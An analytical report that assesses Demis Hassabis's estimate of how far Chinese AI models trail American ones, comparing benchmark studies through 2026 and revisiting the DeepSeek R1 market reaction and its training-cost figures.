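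In a March 2026 analysis, SPAR, an AI safety research programme, compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, and SPAR found no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. This weakens the charge that Chinese companies exaggerate their results more than others do. It doesn't rule out overfitting, though, because independent testers who use the same public questions will also get inflated scores.

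The clearest evidence of a difference also came after Hassabis spoke. *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the creators of the WeirdML benchmark, compared open-weight with closed models on 17 benchmarks. It set a series of score thresholds for each benchmark and measured how long after the first closed model the first open one crossed each threshold. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The results for Chinese open models alone were nearly the same from mid-2024 onwards.

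Hassabis could not have known those figures in January, and they cover some later models, so they don't count against his estimate. They do suggest that six months fit the gap on public tests better than the gap on private ones. The private results may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores.

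American developers have also seen some of the supposedly private questions. Epoch AI's FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid for, is one of the eight private benchmarks in the WeirdML team's analysis. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 scored problems in the hardest section, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved only six problems in that section, or 13 per cent, so knowing even a few in advance could make a large difference. The results don't prove that OpenAI used its access this way, but Chinese developers didn't have that access.

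Epoch AI later corrected errors in a large share of the questions, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, so the errors are unlikely to have produced the gap.

In January, there was good reason to suspect that public tests made Chinese models look somewhat better than they were, but no reliable way to measure how much. For unfamiliar work, seven or eight months would have been a safer guess at the gap than six.

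### What others thought

Several people estimated a smaller gap than Hassabis did. In October 2025, Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. This conflicts less than it appears to with Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models, because it also covered American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which were at times ahead of the Chinese ones.

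One of the most enthusiastic reports, VentureBeat's *Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking emerges as leading open source AI*, said the gap between closed and publicly available models had "effectively collapsed" for high-end reasoning and coding. It cited GPQA scores of 85.7 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking and 84.5 for GPT-5. CAISI ran both models itself and got 83.8 for Kimi and 86.9 for GPT-5. The differences are small, but CAISI's scores put GPT-5 ahead, and its software and hacking results give little support to the claim about coding.

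DeepSeek-V3.2 got a similar reception in December. According to Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us*, it matched GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in several core abilities. But DeepSeek itself conceded, The Decoder reported, that V3.2 still trailed the leading commercial models in breadth of knowledge and on the most complex tasks, and that it had to generate more text to reach an answer. A company trying to win customers has little reason to invent such weaknesses, so this is fairly strong evidence that the gap hadn't closed.

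METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, estimated a slightly larger gap than Hassabis did. Its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (March 2025) estimated that open-weight models matched the best models from seven months earlier, at between a fifth and a twenty-eighth of the cost. R1 did relatively well on general tasks but poorly on AI research, where it was only about as good as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024.

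In June METR estimated how long a software task each model could complete half the time. The estimate was 31 minutes for the May 2025 version of R1, compared with 29 minutes for Anthropic's best model of October 2024 and 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1, from that December. DeepSeek was therefore about six or seven months behind. The estimate for OpenAI's o3, released six weeks before the new R1, was 92 minutes. These are rough estimates, with a range of 13 to 64 minutes for R1, and METR had spent only about a day on getting the best performance from each model.

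Competitors and suppliers were vaguer. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the United States was "not far ahead", which would fit almost any estimate in this section. In a report from about the time of Hassabis's interviews, which the Chinese portal NetEase reposted, OpenAI claimed a "meaningful lead" for American models in science and complex reasoning. OpenAI also described China's progress in 2025 as uneven, which it attributed to limited access to computing power, but acknowledged that the country now had many models near the frontier.

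### Had people really thought it was one or two years?

Hassabis told Bloomberg that the gap was not "one or two years." In Gülen's account of the CNBC interview, the phrase refers to how long ago people had expected China to be further behind.

On Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models were more than a year behind in early 2024. None surpassed GPT-4 until May of that year, 14 months after OpenAI released it. An estimate of one year would have been about right at the time, but two years would have been too long. The scores don't show how many experts held either view. By March 2025, METR was already publishing an estimate of seven months, and Emberson's estimate of three months followed in October. Judging by these estimates, the belief Hassabis was correcting was out of date well before he spoke. His own figure lay between the two.

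## How has the gap changed since?

The gap narrowed during 2026 on most measures that were repeated with the same method. By early December, the best Chinese model trailed the best American model by about three months on one widely used index, half the lag Hassabis had estimated. In hacking, the gap was still six to seven months in the last estimate of the year.

### The spring estimates

In April, Stanford University's yearly AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 held first place in March, and that the gap had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Rogelberg (2026) reported the finding under the headline *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the Stanford report called the gap "effectively closed" and noted that American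 and Chinese models had swapped first place several times since early 2025. On Epoch AI's index, by contrast, no Chinese model had led between 2023 and January 2026.

The 2.7 per cent gap is between scores on a public leaderboard, while the 2023 gaps are between benchmark results, so comparing them probably overstates how much the gap has narrowed. Many public leaderboards use Elo ratings, calculated from users' votes between pairs of answers, and a percentage difference between Elo ratings means very little. A model rated 1,500 is 2.7 per cent ahead of one rated 1,460, and should win about 56 per cent of the votes between them. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would leave that prediction unchanged but shrink the lead to 1.6 per cent.

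Epoch AI published an estimate at the end of May that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, slightly more than its earlier average of three months for 2023 to October 2025. As in its comparison of China with the United States, it counted back from each day up to 28 May, but this time to the last day on which the leading model was not significantly better than the open-weight one. To test for significance, its researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

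That rule favors the trailing models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The difference in scores, which averaged 8 points, also suggests a lag longer than four months, because the American record had risen by only about a point a month over the previous year, from 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

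Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, but its result is nearly as informative about Chinese models, because the strongest open-weight models of the period (DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6) are all Chinese. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored slightly higher than Kimi K2.5 at the end of March, but GLM-5.1 passed it a week later.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, had the highest score of any Chinese model in that data, 151.6. This is between the scores of GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from November, so Kimi K2.6 was between 5 and 8.5 months behind at release. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the same week, is near the top of that range.

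### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) reported that it immediately ranked first among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, with a score of 51. Zhipu placed the model's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 only two months earlier, so Zhipu was in effect claiming to be at most two months behind.

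The US government's testers disagreed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored between 96 and 99 per cent on the three mathematics tests, level with the best American models. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 44, so Chinese models had made no measurable progress on that test in two months. CAISI's estimate of the overall gap nevertheless fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2.

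A month later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which was larger than any recent flagship from Zhipu or DeepSeek. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lagged by six to eight months. He thought the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks".

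Investors seem to have taken a similar view. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that markets reacted sharply to the launch, much as they had to DeepSeek's R1, and that the model had also unsettled American officials.

Fedasiuk's "weeks" fits Artificial Analysis's main index, on which Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind, but not the ECI, on which it was about five months behind. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale and supports a longer lag than the main index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses the Progress Index to put Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights became public. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Kimi K3 had therefore probably just matched GPT-5.5 on the Progress Index,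 though it was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 on the main index.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, estimated that the performance gap between Chinese and American models was 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. Robert Lea, one of its analysts, said Kimi's arrival showed that Zhipu's success "was not a one-off". After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the estimate fell to about 3 per cent, which China Daily called the lowest on record.

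The analysts seem to have used LiveBench, a public ranking of language models across several kinds of task. The Next Web mentions LiveBench alongside the percentages, and attributes the June improvement to GLM-5.2's first place in the ranking's "agentic coding" category or one like it. But neither news report defines the gap, and 3 per cent could mean a relative difference in overall scores or an average over several tests. The trend is more informative than any single figure, as long as the analysts used the same method throughout.

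In August, a separate Bloomberg analysis found that the best American systems were still more capable than the best Chinese ones. It also found that Chinese labs were increasingly winning customers because they charged less, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026).

### The lag in hacking

Government testers have studied hacking more closely than most other skills because capable open-weight models are available to criminals as well as defenders. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute warned that the narrower gap might not last, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large advances in April that no open-weight model had yet matched.

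UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the two best publicly released closed models did so six and seven times. In a second test, on 41 known software flaws, the leading models achieved the most serious outcome in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

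These results show a large difference in ability, but they don't translate directly into months. They were also preliminary, and no one was defending the simulated network. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers would have got less help with an attack from those models, so the difference between what the two sides offered the public was smaller.

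In August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically for security work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

Two months later, GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. Barry reported the lag on 16 October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list the scores in *The Epoch Brief*: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Mythos Preview (April). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

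Epoch AI's estimate of the lag was longer than UK AISI's July estimate, but the two organisations measured it differently. UK AISI counted from one model's release to another's, while Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was two months old. Counted from its announcement on 14 August, GLM-5.3 was about four to five months behind, within UK AISI's range. UK AISI's warning still proved sound, because six months after Mythos Preview appeared, no open-weight model had matched it on Epoch AI's index.

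The lag was similar for a very different skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September test in which models reasoned about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the newest estimate

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, to paying users on 23 October. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. No earlier model whose weights were public or about to be made public had come so close to the top of the index.

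Raschka's 3 December calculation is the newest estimate of how far a leading Chinese model trails. For a given model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on 3 December, scored 368. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so China was well ahead in open-weight models.

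The 93 days include the time that had passed since Moonshot's release. When the company published the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Paying customers had been able to use the model since 23 October, when the lag was 52 days. The 64-day figure is the right one for someone who wants to run the model on their own computers, but the release to paying users is a better date to use when comparing what Chinese and American companies can build.

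Raschka left out closed Chinese models, so the Chinese lag would be even shorter if ByteDance or Alibaba had a better one. In October, Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, gave a similar estimate, telling China Daily that the gap was about two to three months, or one generation of models. He said that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap had been two to three years, much longer than the largest lag Epoch AI has measured, 14 months.

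| Date in 2026 | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford, in The Next Web | Best Chinese and American models on a leaderboard | 2.7% |
| January to May | Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier, general ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| June | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
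| June | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Next Web | Chinese and American models | 6% |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on two indexes | About 1.5 and 5 months |
| July | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, simulated network attack | Step 17 against 28.5 |
| July | Raschka | Kimi K3, when its weights came out | 95 days |
| September | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
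| October | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Chinese and American models | About 3% |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| November | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | 64 days |
| 3 December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The table's fall from eight months to 64 days mixes two measures, so it shouldn't be read as one trend. Repeated measurements made in the same way are better evidence. CAISI's estimate fell by two months between April and June, and Raschka's lag at release fell by a month between July and November. UK AISI's range and Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage also fell. The exception is Epoch AI's average for open-weight models, which rose from three months to four but covers nothing after May.

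Even the series that show the lag shrinking cover short periods, and the lag has shrunk to about two months before and then grown again. Raschka also calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, was 71 days behind in July 2024, and that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the following January.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement about the gap comes from which skills are compared. Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the best American models at programming and at office tasks with many steps, but much weaker in science. Franzen (2026) collected the results in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Kimi beat Opus 5.5 at automating work in business software, 73 per cent to 70, but lost 52 to 61 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 25 to 32 on physics research problems.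 Moonshot's own figures show a wider gap in scientific computing, with 38 per cent for Kimi, 63 for Opus 5.5 and 68 for GPT-6 Astra.

Moonshot's progress since July was just as uneven. Its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, jumped from 13 per cent for Kimi K3 to 67 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its score on the physics problems only rose from 23 to 25. China would therefore appear to catch up very quickly over those three months on an index with many programming tests, but hardly at all on an index of scientific reasoning.

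Benchmarks may also miss weaknesses that matter in ordinary work. In October Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as programming and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. The test was small, with one attempt per task, but it doesn't suggest that the open-weight models were nearly interchangeable with the leaders.

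The gap between the same two models can also look very different in percentages and in months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than two months before GLM-5.2 came out. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 1 per cent lower than GPT-5.5 on a mathematics contest and 47 per cent lower on PortBench. As a test ages and scores approach the maximum, the percentage gap shrinks even if the followers take just as long as before to reach each level.

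Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, by using different tests for different periods. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, one leading laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out how it did so and close the gap. They find that with each new era, the time open models take to match the closed model that began the era has halved.

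Their account explains why the lag can fall to two months and then grow again. But three eras are very few to infer a trend from, and choosing which model begins an era is partly a matter of judgement. Matching that first model is also easier than matching the frontier, because the leaders keep improving. Followers could match each era's first model twice as fast and still be just as far behind the newest one.

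Unreleased models can distort these comparisons. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's successor, said on a Google DeepMind podcast that Google's internal models had been far ahead of its public ones before it released Gemini 4 Argon, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). The difference then shrank as Google released more models. A comparison of public models in September would therefore have underestimated Google.

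### Was Google still at the frontier?

When Hassabis gave his estimate, Google DeepMind had the highest score on Epoch AI's index. For most of the year that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI had the leading models, so the Western lead over China was mostly theirs. According to Epoch AI's May data, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the record on 19 February and lost it to GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later.

In August SemiAnalysis went further and said Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. DeepTech, a Chinese technology publication, reports that SemiAnalysis put Google's chance of returning to the state of the art at zero. Google's new models had disappointed users, Hassabis had given up daily management, and several senior researchers had left, including Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals.

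The test results gave SemiAnalysis some support. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in early September, scored 157 on the ECI, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. scaling01's provisional estimate for Kimi K3 was 155.5, with an upper limit of about 158. On that evidence, no one could confidently say that Google's best public model was better than China's. However, Flash models are Google's smaller, faster ones, so they were a poor guide to what its researchers could build.

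Gemini 4 Argon soon proved the estimate of zero chance wrong. Google released it to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Mantell and Stewart report that it scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Google was closer to the frontier than it had been since February, but it didn't regain the lead. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

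Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times at the end of November that members of the Gemini team had kept the SemiAnalysis report on their desks as motivation and now wanted the firm to retract it. They had a good case against the report's forecast. But by the backward-looking measure Hassabis applied to China, Google was at least six weeks behind when it released Argon to the public, because Fable 5.1 had reached the same score by the beginning of September.

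## Was the reaction to DeepSeek R1 an overreaction?

The stock market overreacted to DeepSeek R1. Investors sold shares in chip companies because they thought cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, but demand rose. People who concluded that China had caught up were also wrong, though Chinese models trailed by only months. But some people also expected in January 2025 that cheap open-weight models would spread through ordinary businesses, and that came true in 2026.

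### January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It had built R1 by training V3, a general-purpose model it released in December, to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had launched the first such model, a preview of o1, only in September 2024. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users, but DeepSeek showed them R1's reasoning and released the model's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use.

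DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the model with the December 2024 version of o1.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Mathematics: MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Programming contests: LiveCodeBench | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Code editing: Aider-Polyglot | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Science: GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% |
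| General knowledge: MMLU | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Short factual questions: SimpleQA | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 were about level in mathematics and contest programming, but o1 answered many more factual questions correctly and was better at editing code. DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the two sets of scores come from different testers. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January, after the site adjusted for the answers' length and formatting.

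Some specialists thought the excitement was out of proportion. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek Debates*, written for SemiAnalysis, that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. Google's model beat R1 on the three benchmarks for which Google gave results, but attracted far less attention. They also accused DeepSeek of leaving out tests that R1 didn't win. That accusation is unfair, since o1 leads on half the tests in the table above.

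Share prices fell on Monday 27 January, a week after the release. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17 per cent of its value in a day. The Edge Singapore put the loss at $589 billion, more than double the previous record for any American company, about $279 billion, which Nvidia had set the September before. The S&P 500 index fell 1.5 per cent. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which build or run data centres, each fell by at least 8.7 per cent, according to NBC DFW. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reports that Arm and Broadcom also lost more than a tenth of their value. By the end of that week, DeepSeek's daily traffic was well above that of Claude and even Gemini, according to Patel and colleagues.

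### The $5.6 million

Much of the alarm came from the claim that DeepSeek had trained its model for under $6 million. The figure was already a month old and referred to V3, not R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculated it by multiplying the hours the chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed with slower connections between chips to comply with American export controls.

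DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips. Processing a trillion *tokens*, the word fragments used to train a language model, took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours (2,048 × 3.7 × 24). DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main training took 14.8 × 180,000, or 2.664 million, chip-hours. The table adds the later stages, including those for R1, whose cost DeepSeek published only in September 2025.

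| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: adapting it to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
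| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for training V3 is believable. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which works out to about 340 trillion per second for each chip, roughly a third of an H800's rated speed at ordinary 16-bit precision. DeepSeek did much of the work at 8-bit precision, which the chip can handle up to twice as fast, so it didn't need exceptional performance from its hardware. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts a similar total, about 2.5 million chip-hours, from the model's size and the usual amount of training data for a model that large. Its dollar estimate is only about half of DeepSeek's because it assumes cheaper computing.

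Many people mistook the price of one training run for the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek had been open about the difference, and its report says immediately after the total that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments", the trial runs in which researchers change one part of a design to see what difference it makes. The figure also excludes salaries and data collection. The $2 rate covers renting the chips for those hours, but not owning a large cluster all year round, which DeepSeek needed for its research. Patel and colleagues write that one of the techniques behind V3's low running costs took a team several months to develop.

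The reported training cost of R1 caused similar confusion. CTV News reported that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1, much less than the figures for American rivals. As Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out, this was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on V3, the model R1 was built on. The $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model, which used other chips.

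In January 2025 Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was withholding how much computing R1 took because the figure would reveal how many chips the company had. The published figure gives this suspicion little support, since R1's own training stages took only about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3, although DeepSeek may have left out failed attempts.

The best-known outside estimate of DeepSeek's total spending comes from SemiAnalysis, which thought that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and faced another $944 million in operating costs. SemiAnalysis doesn't fully explain how it arrived at these numbers, and DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

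The $1.6 billion is nearly 300 times the $5.6 million, but the two figures measure different things. V3's $5.6 million should be compared with the tens of millions of dollars that Patel and colleagues give for training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the $1.6 billion with what American companies spend on data centres. Alphabet alone planned to invest $75 billion in 2025, though much of that was for its other businesses. DeepSeek spent far less on both comparisons, but its total spending was well above $5.6 million.

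### Hassabis's view, then and a year later

Hassabis commented on DeepSeek twice in Paris in February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit. At a Google event on 9 February, he praised the engineering and called the model "probably the best work I've seen come out of China", according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China*. He thought it used only known techniques and made no new scientific advance, but that it "changes things on a geopolitical scale."

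The next day he told Bloomberg that the cost claim was "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round. He also denied that the company was an outlier in efficiency. *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'* (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025) quotes him as saying that Gemini was more efficient for its performance and that "we just don't talk about it very much."

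Hassabis was right about what the $5.6 million covered, but DeepSeek had already said so, and most of the exaggeration came from other people. No one outside Google can check what he said about Gemini, because Google doesn't publish what its models cost to train.

His claim about efficiency is harder to judge. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that DeepSeek's gains were real, noting that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, for comparable or worse results. Most of that saving comes from V3 using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, about an eleventh of the 405 billion that Llama uses. This design, called *mixture of experts*, was several years old. That fits Hassabis's remark about known techniques, but it also means that DeepSeek made much better use of one than Meta did.

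A comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports Hassabis's view less. DeepSeek considered V3 comparable to that model, which Anthropic had released six months earlier. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of four to ten every year, or two to three in six months. By Epoch AI's estimates, V3 used about an eighth as much compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would put DeepSeek well ahead of the trend. However, Epoch AI marks its figure for Claude as speculative, so the difference could come from an overestimate of Claude's compute. Patel and colleagues thought that falling costs were normal in AI but conceded that DeepSeek had been first to reach that combination of cost and ability.

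By January 2026 Hassabis had become more dismissive. In Davos he spoke of "a massive overreaction in the West," as quoted in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). His interviewer had brought up how "cataclysmic" DeepSeek had seemed, so he may have been thinking mostly of the market panic. If he meant the response as a whole, it is hard to see why an event that changed things on a geopolitical scale deserved so much less attention than it got.

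### The demand for chips

Investors feared that if DeepSeek could train a model for $5.6 million, American companies had ordered far too many chips. This fear relied on comparing the cost of one company's final training run with other companies' spending on everything, and on assuming that a company that can train the same model more cheaply will spend less. AI companies have usually kept spending and trained a better model instead. Patel and colleagues calculated that the price of GPT-3-quality text had fallen 1,200-fold, while AI companies' total spending kept rising. Economists call this kind of increase in use after an efficiency gain the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines made Britain burn more coal. Patel and colleagues also reported that rental prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips were already rising because of demand for DeepSeek's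 models.

Reasoning models also add to the demand, because the text they write before answering takes extra compute. Nvidia made this point on the day of the crash, when it called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" and a perfect example of *test-time scaling*, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Test-time scaling means using more compute on each answer to make it better. Nvidia had an interest in calming its shareholders, but it turned out to be right.

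Alphabet announced its $75 billion plan about a week after the crash. By October 2026, it expected to spend up to $205 billion that year, Fortune reported. Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion before the crash and $2.9 trillion after it. Its value passed $4 trillion in July 2025 and $5 trillion that October.

Hassabis's phrase "massive overreaction" describes the sale of chip shares well, but it applies less well to investors who sold because they doubted that AI companies would ever earn back their spending. Higher spending shows that demand for chips didn't fall, but it is little evidence of whether the chips will earn back their cost.

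### Whether China had caught up

R1 came close to the best American models, but OpenAI had already shown results for o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024. It released o3 to the public in April 2025. R1 scores 139.3 on the ECI, compared with 134.1 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 146.8 for o3. Even o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI released 11 days after R1, scores slightly higher, at 141.0.

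Raschka calculates that R1 was a little over four months behind, counting from 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI launched its preview of o1. METR's estimate for open-weight models, two months after R1 came out, was seven months.

A lag of four months was unusually short. Patel and colleagues argued that reasoning was a new field in which a little compute still produced large improvements, so a capable follower could copy the first results quickly. They predicted that the gap would widen as the leaders put more compute into the new method.

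The gap between Chinese and Western models widened for the rest of 2025. DeepSeek's next big release, V3.1 in August, scored 138.5, no better than R1, and by January 2026 Chinese models were nine months behind by Epoch AI's rule. Both the people who had thought a year earlier that China had drawn level and those who expected it to stay within four months were wrong.

### The spread of open-weight models

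By September 2025, R1 was the most downloaded open-weight model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, with 10.9 million downloads, according to Scientific American. But downloads don't show whether anyone found the model useful. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues wrote that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That must be an exaggeration given so many downloads, but R1 did have weaknesses that mattered to businesses. DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper that R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that it was hardly better than V3 at software engineering.

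Cloutier and colleagues thought the newer Chinese models were different. They judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. As a sign of demand, they cited Fireworks, an American company that runs open-weight models for other businesses, which was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March. The comparison is loose, because the two figures are months apart and some of the models on Fireworks aren't Chinese.

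More direct evidence came from Washington in November 2026, when the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees reported that both start-ups and large companies in America were adopting Chinese open-weight models. Their examples included Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs consider the models a security risk and want to keep them out of federal contract work, so they had a reason to stress how far the models had spread. But they gave the same reasons for adoption that customers give, saying the models are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for the job.

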